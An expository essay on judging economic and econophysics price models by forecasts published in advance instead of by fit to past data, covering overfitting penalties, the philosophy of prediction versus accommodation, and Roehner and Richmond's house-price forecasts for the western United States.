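# Testing economic and physics-inspired models by forecasts made in advance rather than by fit to past data

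## Fitting past data and forecasting in advance

A model of prices is an equation, or a set of equations, that relates a price to other things such as income, interest rates or the price's own past. A researcher can test its in-sample fit by comparing it with the data used to build it, or can publish an ex-ante forecast, which is fixed and dated before anyone knows the outcome, and later check whether it was right. The second method is slow, so most tests of house-price and stock-price models use the first or some compromise between the two. But since at least the 1940s, economists have been finding models that fit past data well and forecast poorly.

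Economists usually build such models from the behaviour of people. Buyers and sellers have incomes, costs and expectations, and the price settles where supply meets demand. Econophysics applies methods from physics, mainly statistical physics, to economic questions. It took shape in the mid-1990s, after large sets of financial data became available, and the physicist H. Eugene Stanley coined its name at a conference in Kolkata in 1995. An econophysicist will often start with the price record itself, look for a regular pattern, and explain it by analogy with physical systems made of many interacting parts. The resulting curve may not include incomes or interest rates at all. In 2006, four economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, objected that physicists in the field knew too little of existing economics and believed too readily in universal regularities. The physicist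 Bertrand Roehner has complained that economists seldom offer predictions. A dated forecast lets a reader compare the two kinds of model without first settling this dispute.

### A line through six prices

Suppose a house-price index takes the values in the second row below over six years. To estimate a model, a researcher chooses its form and then finds the numbers, called parameters, that bring it closest to the data. The simplest form is a straight line, price = a + b × year. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors, which here gives a = 96 and b = 4.

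| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 105 | 105 | 115 | 115 | 120 | 118 |
| Line | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Error | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | −1 | 0 | −6 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. For the first six years that is 20/6, or about 3.3. Its square root, the root mean square error, is about 1.8 and has the advantage of being in index points again. R-squared compares the line with a cruder rule that puts every year at the six-year average of 110. The crude rule's squared errors add up to 300 and the line's to 20, so R-squared is 1 − 20/300, or 0.93, and people commonly say that the line "explains" 93 per cent of the variation. (A curve with six parameters could pass through all six points and score a perfect 1.)

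Extending the line gives 124 for year 7, but in this invented history the index is 118. The squared error is 36, about eleven times the in-sample average. A benchmark forecast of "no change", which needs no model, would have given 120 and missed by 2. Researchers also use a version of R-squared for forecasts that replaces the spread around the average with the benchmark's squared errors. Here it is 1 − 36/4, or −8, and any negative value means that the benchmark did better. One year is weak evidence against a straight line, but the same calculation works for a hundred years.

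### Four grades of test

In-sample fit is the easiest test to pass because the researcher has seen every price and can adjust everything, including the form of the equation, the variables and the year the sample begins. Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, noted that economists tend to choose a model after looking at the data. He thought this was legitimate and even necessary for getting ideas. But the standard formulas for uncertainty assume that the model was chosen first, so they give error margins that are too narrow.

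A stricter test withholds one period of data. The researcher might estimate the line on years 1 to 5 and forecast year 6. The withheld year doesn't affect the parameter estimates, but knowledge of it can still influence the researcher's choice of model. Anyone who already knows that prices rose in year 6 can choose a model that predicts a rise, and anyone whose first model fails can try a second without saying so. The test also covers only one period, which may have been unusual.

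Repeated pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts keep one unusual period from dominating the test. The researcher estimates the model on years 1 to 4 and forecasts year 5, then adds year 5 to the data, estimates again and forecasts year 6, continuing to the end of the record. A long series yields dozens of forecast errors, across rises and falls, and no forecast uses parameters estimated from later prices. But the researcher chose the variables and the starting date knowing the whole history. Later information can also enter through the data, a form of look-ahead bias, for instance when a statistical office has since revised its figures.

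An ex-ante forecast is made before the outcome exists, so the forecaster cannot choose equations to fit that outcome. But a forecaster can still issue ten forecasts and later mention only the one that came true, or word a forecast so that several outcomes would seem to confirm it.

### Cowles and the scoring of forecasts

Loose wording was already a problem for the American investment analyst Alfred Cowles, who began collecting the published forecasts of stock-market professionals at the end of 1927. *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) covered 45 agencies. By Cowles's account, 20 fire insurance companies and 16 financial services had tried to pick individual shares that would do well, and a group of financial publications had tried to predict the overall market. These were ex-ante forecasts because they were published before the outcome, though Cowles devised the scoring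 himself.

In a passage quoted by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, Cowles found that 24 publications, as a group, fell 4 per cent a year short of the average of purely random performances between January 1928 and June 1932. He also created 24 imaginary records of random moves at random intervals, and the best real forecaster did no better than the best of these. In 1931, when the market fell by 54 per cent, there were sixteen bullish forecasts for every three bearish ones.

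Cowles (1944), in *Stock Market Forecasting*, followed 11 of the forecasters further, in most cases to July 1943. Many of their statements were loose enough that the forecaster could later have argued for a different reading, so two readers separately graded how bullish each one was. Cowles turned the average grade into a share of funds to hold in stocks: everything for fully bullish, half for doubtful, and nothing for fully bearish. His benchmark was an investor who always held half his funds in stocks. Over 6,904 forecasts, the 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by an average of 0.2 per cent a year. The best was ahead by 6.02 per cent a year and the worst behind by 5.62, but Cowles discounted the best result because a group of 11 forecasters with no skill would probably include one with a good record.

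Cowles then traced the best forecaster's published record back to 1903 and found that over forty years it came out 3.3 per cent a year ahead of simply holding stocks. People who cite him as having proved forecasting impossible tend to leave this out. The forecaster had not been singled out using the years before 1928, so those years are a fairer test than the later ones, and Cowles concluded that the success was probably not all accident. His choice of benchmark has also drawn criticism. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, point to later work showing that Cowles's test of the Dow Theory, a method of reading trends in stock averages, compared returns without adjusting for risk. A forecaster who holds cash half the time may earn less than the market and still have done well for the risk taken.

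A forecaster can spare everyone the two readers by stating five things at the outset:

- the quantity, down to which index, who publishes it, and whether it allows for inflation;
- the date, or a window with both ends given, because "prices will fall" comes true sooner or later;
- a tolerance, such as plus or minus 3 points, or else a probability;
- the benchmark forecast to beat;
- what would count as failure, including awkward cases such as a fall that arrives a month after the window closes.

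For the invented index, a scorable forecast would be that the first published figure for year 7 will lie between 121 and 127. The forecast would fail if the figure fell outside that range or was closer to 120 than to 124. A probability is harder to score. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of a fall and prices rise, that single result does not show that the forecast was wrong. Testing it requires many such forecasts, to see whether prices fall about 70 per cent of the time.

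### Klein's model and the year 1948

Christ's paper is an early example of testing a model on a single withheld sample. The economist Lawrence Klein had built a fifteen-equation model of the United States economy, estimated on data from 1921 to 1941. Andrew Marshall tested it on 1946 and 1947, and several equations failed badly; the prediction for consumer spending was about 15 per cent too low. Christ dropped or replaced the failing equations and estimated the model again with 1946 and 1947 included. Because those two years were now part of the fit, he tested the revised model on 1948.

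He ran two checks, and their results differed because an equation can perform as well as it always has and still be no use for forecasting. The first tested whether each equation's error in 1948 was about as large as its past errors would suggest, and nine of the ten equations passed. The second compared the model's forecasts with those of two "naive models", one predicting no change from 1947 and the other predicting the same change as the year before. Each naive model came closer than Klein's revised model on 7 of 13 variables. For disposable income (in billions of 1934 dollars), the model gave 70.9, "no change" gave 78.2, and the actual figure was 79.9.

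Milton Friedman, in a comment printed with Christ's paper, thought the second check much more important. He wrote that the equations' fit to the data they came from was "a test primarily of the skill and patience of the analyst". He treated the naive models as a baseline for comparison, not as rival theories. In his view, a model that cannot beat a forecast of "no change" has not captured any of the forces that make for change. Christ had suggested that the model might still be useful for predicting the effects of new policies, which a naive model cannot do. Friedman replied that a naive model does make such a prediction, namely that the policies will have no effect. He saw no reason to trust a model on policy changes when it had just failed on ordinary ones, though he accepted that a single year could not settle the matter.

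Klein blamed the data. Christ's series showed real output falling by more than 10 per cent from 1946 to 1947, while employment rose by 2.5 million and the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production rose from 170 to 187. Klein did not believe the fall and suspected that faulty price indexes had produced it. This objection is serious and applies generally, because any forecast can fail because of bad inputs as well as a bad theory. Christ checked it by making rough corrections to the 1946 figures. The error for disposable income shrank from 9.0 to 6.2, but the error for consumption grew from 2.6 to 7.5, and a forecast of "no change" was still more accurate for both.

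Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, generalized the principle by arguing that comparing a hypothesis's predictions with experience is the only relevant test of its validity. He added a qualification that bears directly on the four grades: a prediction can concern a past event, such as one in 1906, provided the person making it does not know what the records show. On that view, a test on withheld data can be as good as an ex-ante forecast if the researcher does not know the data. That is possible for obscure records, but hard to believe of anyone modelling stock prices around 1929 or house prices around 2007.

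### Exchange rates and "no change"

The best-known repeated pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts in economics are of exchange rates. In the 1970s economists developed several models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one case, trade balances. The models fitted the data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound, the yen and an average of currencies. They estimated each model on monthly data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added the next month's data and repeated both steps, continuing to June 1981. They avoided seasonally adjusted data partly because the adjustment can use figures from after the forecast date.

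Meese and Rogoff also gave the models a large advantage by feeding in the interest rates and money supplies that actually occurred, which a real forecaster in 1977 would have had to guess. None of the three models in its main version beat a "no change" forecast on root mean square error for any currency at any horizon. In one set of variants, which used price levels in place of money supplies, the models' errors for the dollar–mark rate were 3.31 to 3.78 per cent at one month, against 3.17 for "no change", and 15.25 to 17.52 per cent at twelve months, against 12.98.

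"No change" was not a good forecast either. It missed the yen by about 18 per cent at twelve months, and Meese and Rogoff concluded only that the models were not significantly better, which is a weaker claim than that exchange rates are unpredictable. They also tried other estimation methods, other measures of money and other stand-ins for expected inflation. A few combinations beat "no change" for one currency at one horizon, mostly by a very small margin. Such a search would normally make a result suspect, but here it makes the models' failure more convincing because it gave them more chances to win. A companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983), set the parameters to a wide range of values from theory and earlier studies instead of estimating them. The models still did poorly up to a year ahead, so badly estimated parameters were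 not the main problem.

Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list a series of papers, from 2008 onwards, that challenge this result. In these papers, models based on the Taylor rule (a formula for how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output) forecast exchange rates better than "no change" out of sample. But the economists who built the models already knew which earlier models had failed and how exchange rates had moved over most of the test period, which gave them an advantage.

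## Why a forecast made in advance is the harder test

A record of prices contains noise as well as patterns that will continue. Least squares fits the parameters to both, so some of the noise always affects the estimates, which improves the fit to past data but makes the forecasts worse. For linear models, both effects have simple formulas.

### How much a fit flatters a model

Suppose that each of n observations equals a true linear relationship plus independent noise with variance s². Someone who knew the true relationship would have an average squared error of s². A researcher who estimates k parameters, counting the constant, will seem to do better. The squared noise adds up to about ns², and fitting each parameter removes about s² of it. That leaves (n − k)s², so the expected in-sample error is s²(1 − k/n).

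When the fitted line is tested on data with the same inputs but new noise, the noise it absorbed, ks² in total, becomes an error in the line and adds to the new noise. The expected error is therefore s²(1 + k/n), compared with s²(1 − k/n) on the original data. A lecture slide by the computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives both formulas, and the notes for the University of Michigan's *DATASCI 415* derive the difference, 2ks²/n.

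For the straight line through six invented house prices, k is 2 and n is 6, so the expected squared error on fresh data is twice the in-sample error. Forecasting year 7 is harder still, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance. Even if the true path were a straight line, the expected squared error there would be 2.8 times the in-sample error. The six-parameter curve through all six prices predicts 250 for year 7, when the index was 118.

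Ten columns of random numbers can look like a respectable economic model when fitted to past data. With 40 yearly observations, the data can vary around their average in 39 independent directions, and each random column accounts for one of them, so the expected R-squared is 10/39, or about 0.26. On new data, the model's expected squared error is 1.275s², where s² is the variance of the data. The historical average has an expected squared error of 1.025s², because it has just one parameter to estimate. The forecast version of R-squared, which is one minus the ratio of these errors, is therefore about −0.24.

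### Adding the gap back

A researcher can add the expected gap to the in-sample error before comparing models, since the gap has a formula. Carnegie Mellon University's *lecture 21* describes one such correction, Mallows' Cp, which is the in-sample mean squared error plus 2ks²/n, with an estimate in place of s². For the six prices, the straight line's errors give an estimate of 20/(6 − 2) = 5.

| Model | Parameters | In-sample error | Penalty | Total |
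|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year average | 1 | 50.0 | 1.7 | 51.7 |
| Straight line | 2 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Curve through every point | 6 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The line scores better than the perfect fit. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which extends the idea to any model that assigns probabilities to data. AIC is usually written as 2k minus twice the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, where k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower scores are better. For linear models with a known noise variance, AIC and Cp are equivalent.

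Cross-validation makes a similar correction without a formula. In the leave-one-out form, the researcher drops one observation, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. For the straight line, the mean squared error rises from 3.3 to 5.1. But the method suits price records poorly because it uses data from year 4 to "predict" year 3. Repeated pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts, like those of Meese and Rogoff, avoid this by estimating the parameters only from data that precede each forecast.

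The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how badly a model will forecast, so counting them cannot replace a check on new data. A model with as many parameters as observations can fit the observations perfectly, and forecasts are usually at their worst near that point. With far more parameters, they sometimes improve again, a pattern that machine-learning researchers call double descent. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) notes that this can happen even in linear regression. *What is overfitting* (2021) argues that such results are puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better.

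### Two series that both rise

The height of a child who grew exactly 6 centimetres a year would "explain" 93 per cent of the variation in the invented house-price index. Height is a straight-line function of the year here, so it fits exactly as well as the year does. Almost anything that rises steadily will have a high R-squared against a price that also rises steadily, so a high R-squared is very easy to get for house prices and stock prices.

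Economists call a convincing fit between unrelated series a spurious regression. It can occur even when neither series has a steady trend. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus a random step, so the series wanders with no tendency to return. In 1974 Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated pairs of unrelated random walks by computer, and about three-quarters of the pairs showed a statistically significant relationship at the usual 5 per cent level.

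The test fails because it treats the errors as independent. In a random walk, each shock stays in every later value, so forty years of prices may contain only two or three large swings. Another series can appear to fit the prices just by matching those swings by chance. The ordinary AIC penalty doesn't solve this either, because it overstates how much information the data contain when errors are correlated in this way.

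One remedy is to model yearly changes instead of levels. The child's growth is the same every year, so it can't explain why house prices rose by 10 points in one year and by nothing in another. But modeling only changes discards information about real long-run links, such as the one between house prices and rents. Cointegration tests check whether two wandering series stay close together, but they need long records, and a researcher can try many of them until one passes. A forecast made in advance is a harder test because, if the link was a coincidence, nothing will hold the two series together after the forecast is published. "No change" is also a demanding benchmark, because no forecast of a true random walk based on its own past has a smaller expected squared error.

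### A hundred useless predictors

Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless predictors of house prices separately, each at the 5 per cent level. Each predictor has a 95 per cent chance of correctly failing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The researcher therefore has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" predictor, and on average will find five. Related predictors, such as several interest rates, would lower the 99.4 per cent but leave the average at five.

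The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example that the statistician Leslie Kish discussed in 1959. A study compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and weaning, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance.

A researcher who reports all 100 tests can correct for them, for example by requiring each predictor to pass at the 0.05 per cent level, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5 per cent. A reader who sees only one regression with one predictor cannot make this correction. AIC does not make it either, because it counts the parameters in the published model but not the models the researcher discarded. It is also more lenient than the 5 per cent test. In large samples, adding a useless predictor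 improves the AIC score about 16 per cent of the time, so 100 of them would produce about 16 apparent improvements. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology warn that the formula understates the gap when the researcher chooses the form of the model adaptively, and suggest thinking of the effective number of parameters as larger than the official number.

*Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (Fatollahi and Alishahi, 2022) discusses an extreme case. A researcher finds the best-fitting cubic, say 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7, and declares that those four numbers are part of the theory. The model now has no adjustable parameters, so it receives no penalty. Treated the same way, the curve through all six house prices would have a total of 0 in the table above and would beat the straight line. The formula allows this. Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that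 AIC is reliable only if the researcher had a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each model. If a theory had supplied the cubic's four numbers beforehand, the excellent fit would be strong evidence for it.

Withholding data helps, but a search through enough predictors can still find useless ones that pass by chance. A useless predictor has a 5 per cent chance of passing on the first half of the data and the same chance on the second half. Among 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes both tests is 22 per cent. Among 1,000, it is 92 per cent. Selecting trading rules this way is known as backtest overfitting. A forecast made in advance ends the search on the date it is published. The forecaster may have tried 1,000 predictors by then, but each useless one has only a 5 per cent chance of passing on the data to come.

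### Mill, Keynes and a hundred coin tosses

Predictivism is the view in philosophy of science that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). William Whewell held in the 1840s that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers should give them so much weight.

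In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it, and that reason adds to the support the data later provide. A hypothesis proposed only because it fits the data lacks this additional support. Keynes held that if the early hypothesis was merely a guess, the fact that it came first adds nothing.

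Bayes factors make this argument easier to check. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this factor gives the odds after it. Suppose one model predicts that house prices will turn down in year 7, while another predicts only that they will turn down sometime in years 1 to 10, with each year equally likely. The two models start out equally probable, and prices turn down in year 7. The first model gave this outcome a probability of 1 and the second gave it 1/10, so the Bayes factor is 10 and the first model is now ten times as probable as the second.

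The second modeller can now fill in "year 7" and claim an equally good fit. But that version started with only a tenth of the second model's probability, so the odds are still ten to one. The philosopher Colin Howson used an argument of this form against predictivism. The calculation penalizes the model for its flexibility, regardless of when anyone wrote anything down. Another criterion, BIC, rests on similar reasoning. As Fatollahi and Alishahi explain, it estimates the average probability a model gives the data across all its possible parameter values, and its penalty is k times the logarithm of n.

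The best-known case on the other side is a coin-toss example from *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988). One person watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, reports the results, and predicts heads on the next toss. A second person predicts all 100 results before any toss, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both now assert the same sequence, supported by the same 99 tosses. But people Maher asked gave the first person's final prediction a probability of about a half and the second person's a probability close to one.

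Maher explains the difference by asking whether each person has a reliable method. A reliable predictor would be certain to get the 99 tosses right, while a guesser would have a chance of 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the Bayes factor in favour of reliability is about 6 × 10²⁹. That would convince someone who had started out thinking the chances of a reliable method were one in a trillion. The person who read back the results would have got them right with or without a reliable method, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't move. Price forecasts can't produce evidence on this scale. If prices fall in one year out of four, and a good model's forecasts of a fall come true 80 per cent of the time, one correct forecast of a fall gives a factor of 0.8/0.25, or 3.2. (The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later claimed a Bayes factor for a forecast of Japan's Nikkei index.)

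Maher's example depends on the sequence looking random. Marc Lange, in a reply summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changed the first 99 tosses to a strict alternation of tails and heads. In that version it hardly matters who predicted the tosses, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. A successful forecast adds more support to a price model that is just an unexplained curve, which is closer to Maher's case, than to one with an obvious and well-understood mechanism, which is closer to Lange's.

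Maher also cites Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 left gaps in a table of 62 chemical elements and described three elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical until others discovered the first, gallium, and then the second, scandium. The two discoveries added very little data, but confidence in the third prediction rose sharply. Historians still disagree about how much of this rise was due to the predictions. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that some of Mendeleev's other predictions were wrong and that the table also organized a great deal of known chemistry, so the case can't settle the argument.

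### When fitted data do count

Data used to build a hypothesis can still support it, although some predictivists have claimed that they give it no support at all. Howson's counterexample is an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone who draws many tickets and estimates the share from them has built the estimate to fit the data, and the data support it very well. A long record of house prices can support an estimate of their average growth in the same way, provided that the growth rate hasn't changed.

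According to John Worrall, data used to set a parameter support the resulting version of a theory only if there is independent reason to accept the theory itself. The urn meets this condition because everyone agrees on how random draws work. If a bubble's end date is one of the parameters of a fitted curve, a close fit supports that date only if there are other grounds for believing that bubbles follow the curve. The fit can't supply those grounds by itself if many other curves would have fitted equally well.

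Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already in hand, is faulty only when the method used fails to guard against overfitting. They imagined two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory on the first part and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. If the two theories are the same, or if their AIC scores can be calculated and compared, Penny's successful prediction adds no evidence for her theory. It does add evidence if nobody knows what the theories are or how the scientists arrived at them, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part of the data.

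This seems right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily on AIC. Douglas and Magnus reply that AIC rests on assumptions that can't be checked using AIC, and that it requires a sensible grouping of models into families, which has to come from theory. A successful prediction gives some assurance on both points. In most published work on prices, readers don't have a record of every model the researcher tried, so they are in the position of someone who doesn't know how Annie worked.

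### The same equation on two dates

Suppose two economists publish the same house-price equation with the same coefficients, one in 2000 and the other in 2010, after seeing the decade's prices. The equation's errors for 2001 to 2010 are the same in both cases, and so is its forecast for 2011. It seems absurd to trust one version more because of its publication date. In *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) presents the objection that whether a theorist predicted or accommodated a result is an accident of biography, while the support for a theory should depend on its content and the evidence. Giving predictions more weight also seems to reward ignorance, since a researcher would do better not to know some of the data.

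The date matters because an economist writing in 2010 could have adjusted the coefficients to that decade's noise, selected this equation from 200 candidates because it had done best since 2000, and reported only the winner. The economist writing in 2000 could have done this only with earlier prices. A poor equation would therefore probably have had large errors over the decade if it was published in 2000, but could easily have small ones if it was published in 2010. Maher makes the same point about probability. How the fit came about is part of the reader's evidence, along with the fit itself, and Bayesian reasoning does not require the reader to ignore it.

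The date an equation was written is some of the best evidence readers of economic papers have about how it was chosen, because they almost never have a complete log of the economist's work. If they had such a log for the second economist and could correct for every model in it, they should give the date little weight. They should also trust the two equations equally once they learn that the two are identical, because the earlier one's record then counts for both. Keynes and Mill were right that the date itself doesn't change how closely an equation matches any given price, whether it is true, or how it will do in 2011.

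Making a forecast earlier doesn't make up for having less data. An economist writing in 2010 has ten more years of data than one writing in 2000 and, other things equal, should be able to estimate a better equation. The later equation may well be the better one for forecasting 2011, even though it hasn't yet had as hard a test as the earlier one.

Forecasts made in advance can still be reported selectively, if only the successful forecasters are counted. Douglas and Magnus cite Eric Barnes's version of the coin example, in which many people try to predict the tosses. If the group is large enough, someone who predicts them correctly looks like a lottery winner. If 1,024 people guess whether prices will rise or fall in each of ten years, with even odds each time, luck alone will produce one perfect record on average. Cowles had the same worry about his best forecaster. The remedy is to count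 everyone who made a forecast, including those who no longer mention theirs.

Philosophers disagree about how large the advantage of prediction is. Douglas and Magnus think it is worth having in most scientific work, because a successful prediction guards against several faults at once and researchers can rarely check for each of them directly. Syrjänen thinks it is modest and limited to special cases, and that a larger amount of evidence the theory was built to fit can often outweigh it. House prices and stock prices seem to be cases that favour prediction, because researchers can choose among hundreds of variables, the records contain few independent swings, and hardly anyone publishes a list of failed attempts. But the quantity of evidence still matters, as Syrjänen argues, because one correct forecast with a Bayes factor of 3 can't outweigh a large body of good evidence against the model.

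Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has already announced a prediction has a motive to fake or trim the data to match it, while one who builds the hypothesis afterwards can adjust the hypothesis instead. Readers should therefore be a little more confident that accommodated data are accurate, and some of that confidence carries over to the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. Raising the probability that the data are accurate from 0.90 to 0.99 then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.75 to 0.795.

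Dellsén doesn't claim that this effect usually outweighs the advantages of prediction. He thinks both are present in most cases, with no obvious way to tell which is larger. He also accepts that the effect almost disappears when other researchers could easily check the data, as they can for most forecasts of share prices and many of house prices. A forecaster can't alter the closing value of the Nikkei or an official house-price index, and anyone can look them up. The argument is stronger when forecasters compile their own price series, or wait until the outcome is known before deciding which of several indexes they meant.

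## Roehner and Richmond's house-price forecasts for the western United States, London, Dublin and Hong Kong

Between 2005 and 2016 two physicists, Bertrand Roehner in Paris and Peter Richmond in Dublin, published forecasts of how house prices would fall in four overheated markets. They gave yearly rates or a complete curve. The forecast periods have now ended, so anyone can check the forecasts against published prices. Roehner and Richmond assumed that a house-price boom would end much as earlier booms in the same place had ended, and their formula does not include incomes or interest rates.

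### Three kinds of buyer

The forecasts concern bubbles, meaning price rises that continue because buyers expect further rises. In *Property bubble in Hong Kong*, Richmond and Roehner (2016) explain bubbles by a change in who is buying. The first buyers are users, who want a home to live in. Low interest rates help them at the start, but they drop out as prices outrun their incomes. Other buyers are investors who want rent. Tenants' incomes limit rents, so rents rise more slowly than prices and the yield, which is a year's rent divided by the price, shrinks until these investors leave too. The remaining buyers want only to resell at a higher price. High prices don't deter them, but they have no reason to hold a flat once its price stops rising, so a modest dip can set off a rush to sell.

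In Hong Kong the yield fell from about 5.6 per cent in 2003 to about 3 per cent in 2015, so the price of a flat rose from about 18 years' rent to about 33. The same mechanism implies that sales should drop sharply before prices fall. Britain's Office for National Statistics found something similar in London, where sales tend to lead prices by a few months (ONS, 2018). In Hong Kong, however, sales began to fall in late 2010, five years before prices dipped, so a drop in sales isn't much help in predicting when prices will peak.

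Roehner also expects speculation to raise the prices of expensive items by a larger multiple than those of cheap ones, which he calls the price multiplier effect. If p₁ is the price at the start of a boom and A is the peak price divided by p₁, the rule is A = m ln p₁ + b, with m positive. His 2000 paper *Speculative trading* gives figures for the twenty districts of Paris in the boom that began in the mid-1980s. After adjusting for inflation, the ten districts that were most expensive in 1984 peaked at an average of 2.45 times their starting price, and the ten cheapest at 2.18 times. The tendency is loose, since the 15th district was among the six most expensive and only doubled. The effect was larger for old French stamps during the Second World War, when, as Roehner explains in *Determining bottom price-levels after a speculative peak*, people had high inflation and little else to buy.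 One stamp priced at 5,000 francs in 1938 peaked at 5.56 times that price in real terms, and a 9-franc stamp at 1.93 times.

The rule had mixed results in Hong Kong. Flats on Hong Kong Island were more expensive to begin with than those in the suburban New Territories and rose by a larger multiple, as expected. But large flats also cost more per square metre than small ones, and they rose by a smaller multiple, with a strong negative correlation in both places. Richmond and Roehner describe this as surprising and suggest that taxes on luxury purchases may be the reason. Yet in their conclusion they list the price multiplier effect among the regularities seen in the Hong Kong boom, without mentioning the exception. The effect isn't part of the forecasting formula, so this failure doesn't by itself count against the forecasts, but it weakens the claim that all speculative peaks behave alike.

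### The shape of a peak

In *Real estate price peaks*, Roehner (2005) collected property booms, including those in Port Said after the Suez Canal opened, Melbourne in the 1880s and Tokyo a century later, and drew some rules of thumb from them. Prices rise for roughly six or seven years and fall for about as long, though the fall is often a little shorter. They usually stay below three times their starting level, because incomes limit them. Soft landings, in which prices level off at the top, have rarely if ever happened. The 2016 paper adds that prices at the bottom are only slightly higher than at the start.

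That last rule looks too strong as a general law. According to Oxford Economics' *More pain likely for global housing markets* (2023), the last three worldwide slumps reversed about 50 per cent of real gains, although the figure was 70 to 100 per cent in some countries. Stockhammer, Tippet and Kohler (2026), in *What goes up, must come down*, argue that the size of booms and busts depends on institutions that encourage speculation, which differ between countries. If so, Roehner was sensible to base each forecast on earlier peaks in the same market.

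He describes a peak with the formula

p(t) = p₂ exp(−|(t − t₂)/τ|^α)

where p₂ is the highest price and t₂ is its date. The parameter τ (tau) sets the width of the peak. At τ years before or after the top, the price is 37 per cent of p₂, whatever the value of α. The parameter α (alpha) sets the shape. If α is 1, the price falls by the same percentage every year. If α is below 1, the fall is steepest just after the peak and then slackens, while a value above 1 gives a rounded top and percentage falls that grow with time.

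Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(ln(p₂/p)) = α ln|t − t₂| − α ln τ

Least squares then gives α as the slope, and τ follows from the intercept. Roehner fits the rising and falling sides separately, so the two need not match exactly. To make a forecast, he takes α and τ from an earlier fall and starts the curve at the latest peak. But p₂ and t₂ must be observed, so the formula cannot predict when a peak will arrive, and anyone who uses it must first decide that the peak has passed.

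### The western United States, 2005 to 2011

Roehner's 2005 paper is dated 11 July 2005, when house prices in the western United States were still rising. Working from three earlier peaks in the median price of new houses there since the 1960s, he forecast that once the downturn came, prices would fall by an average of about 6 per cent a year for five years. He declined to say when it would come, because that depended on interest and exchange rates, and referred readers to two other physicists, Wei-Xing Zhou and Didier Sornette, who had just put the national turning point around mid-2006.

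The parameters printed with this forecast do not agree with it. Roehner gives α as almost exactly 1 and τ as about 13.5 quarters, which he converts to 3.3 years. With those values, the formula gives a fall of 26 per cent in the first year and 77 per cent over five years. It also implies that prices rose to almost seven times their starting level in the six and a half years before the peak, which breaks his own rule that this multiple stays below three. A steady fall of 6 per cent a year would require a τ of about 16 years.

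The most likely explanation is an error in the units of τ. If τ were 13.5 years, the price would fall by 7 per cent a year, close to the 6.5 per cent he reports for the two earlier declines. The values of τ in the Hong Kong paper are also all between 10 and 16 years. He may instead have fitted the formula to something other than the price itself, such as its excess over some base level. It is fair to score the forecast on the 6 per cent figure because he stated it in words and drew it on his chart.

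The annual figures peaked in 2006 and reached their low in 2011. The western median fell by 32 per cent after inflation over those five years, according to Demo Memo's *New Single-Family Home Prices* (2012), which draws on Census Bureau data. The median can change just because builders sell a different mix of houses, but the Census Bureau's *Price Indexes of New Single-Family Houses Sold Including Lot Value* tracks the price of a fixed type of house. Its index for the West fell from 105.2 to 83.2 over the same period, while consumer prices rose by nearly 12 per cent.

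| New houses in the West, 2006 to 2011 | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roehner's forecast | −27% | −6% |
| Median price, after inflation | −32% | −7.5% |
| Fixed type of house, after inflation | −29% | −6.7% |
| Average price, before inflation | −26% | −5.8% |

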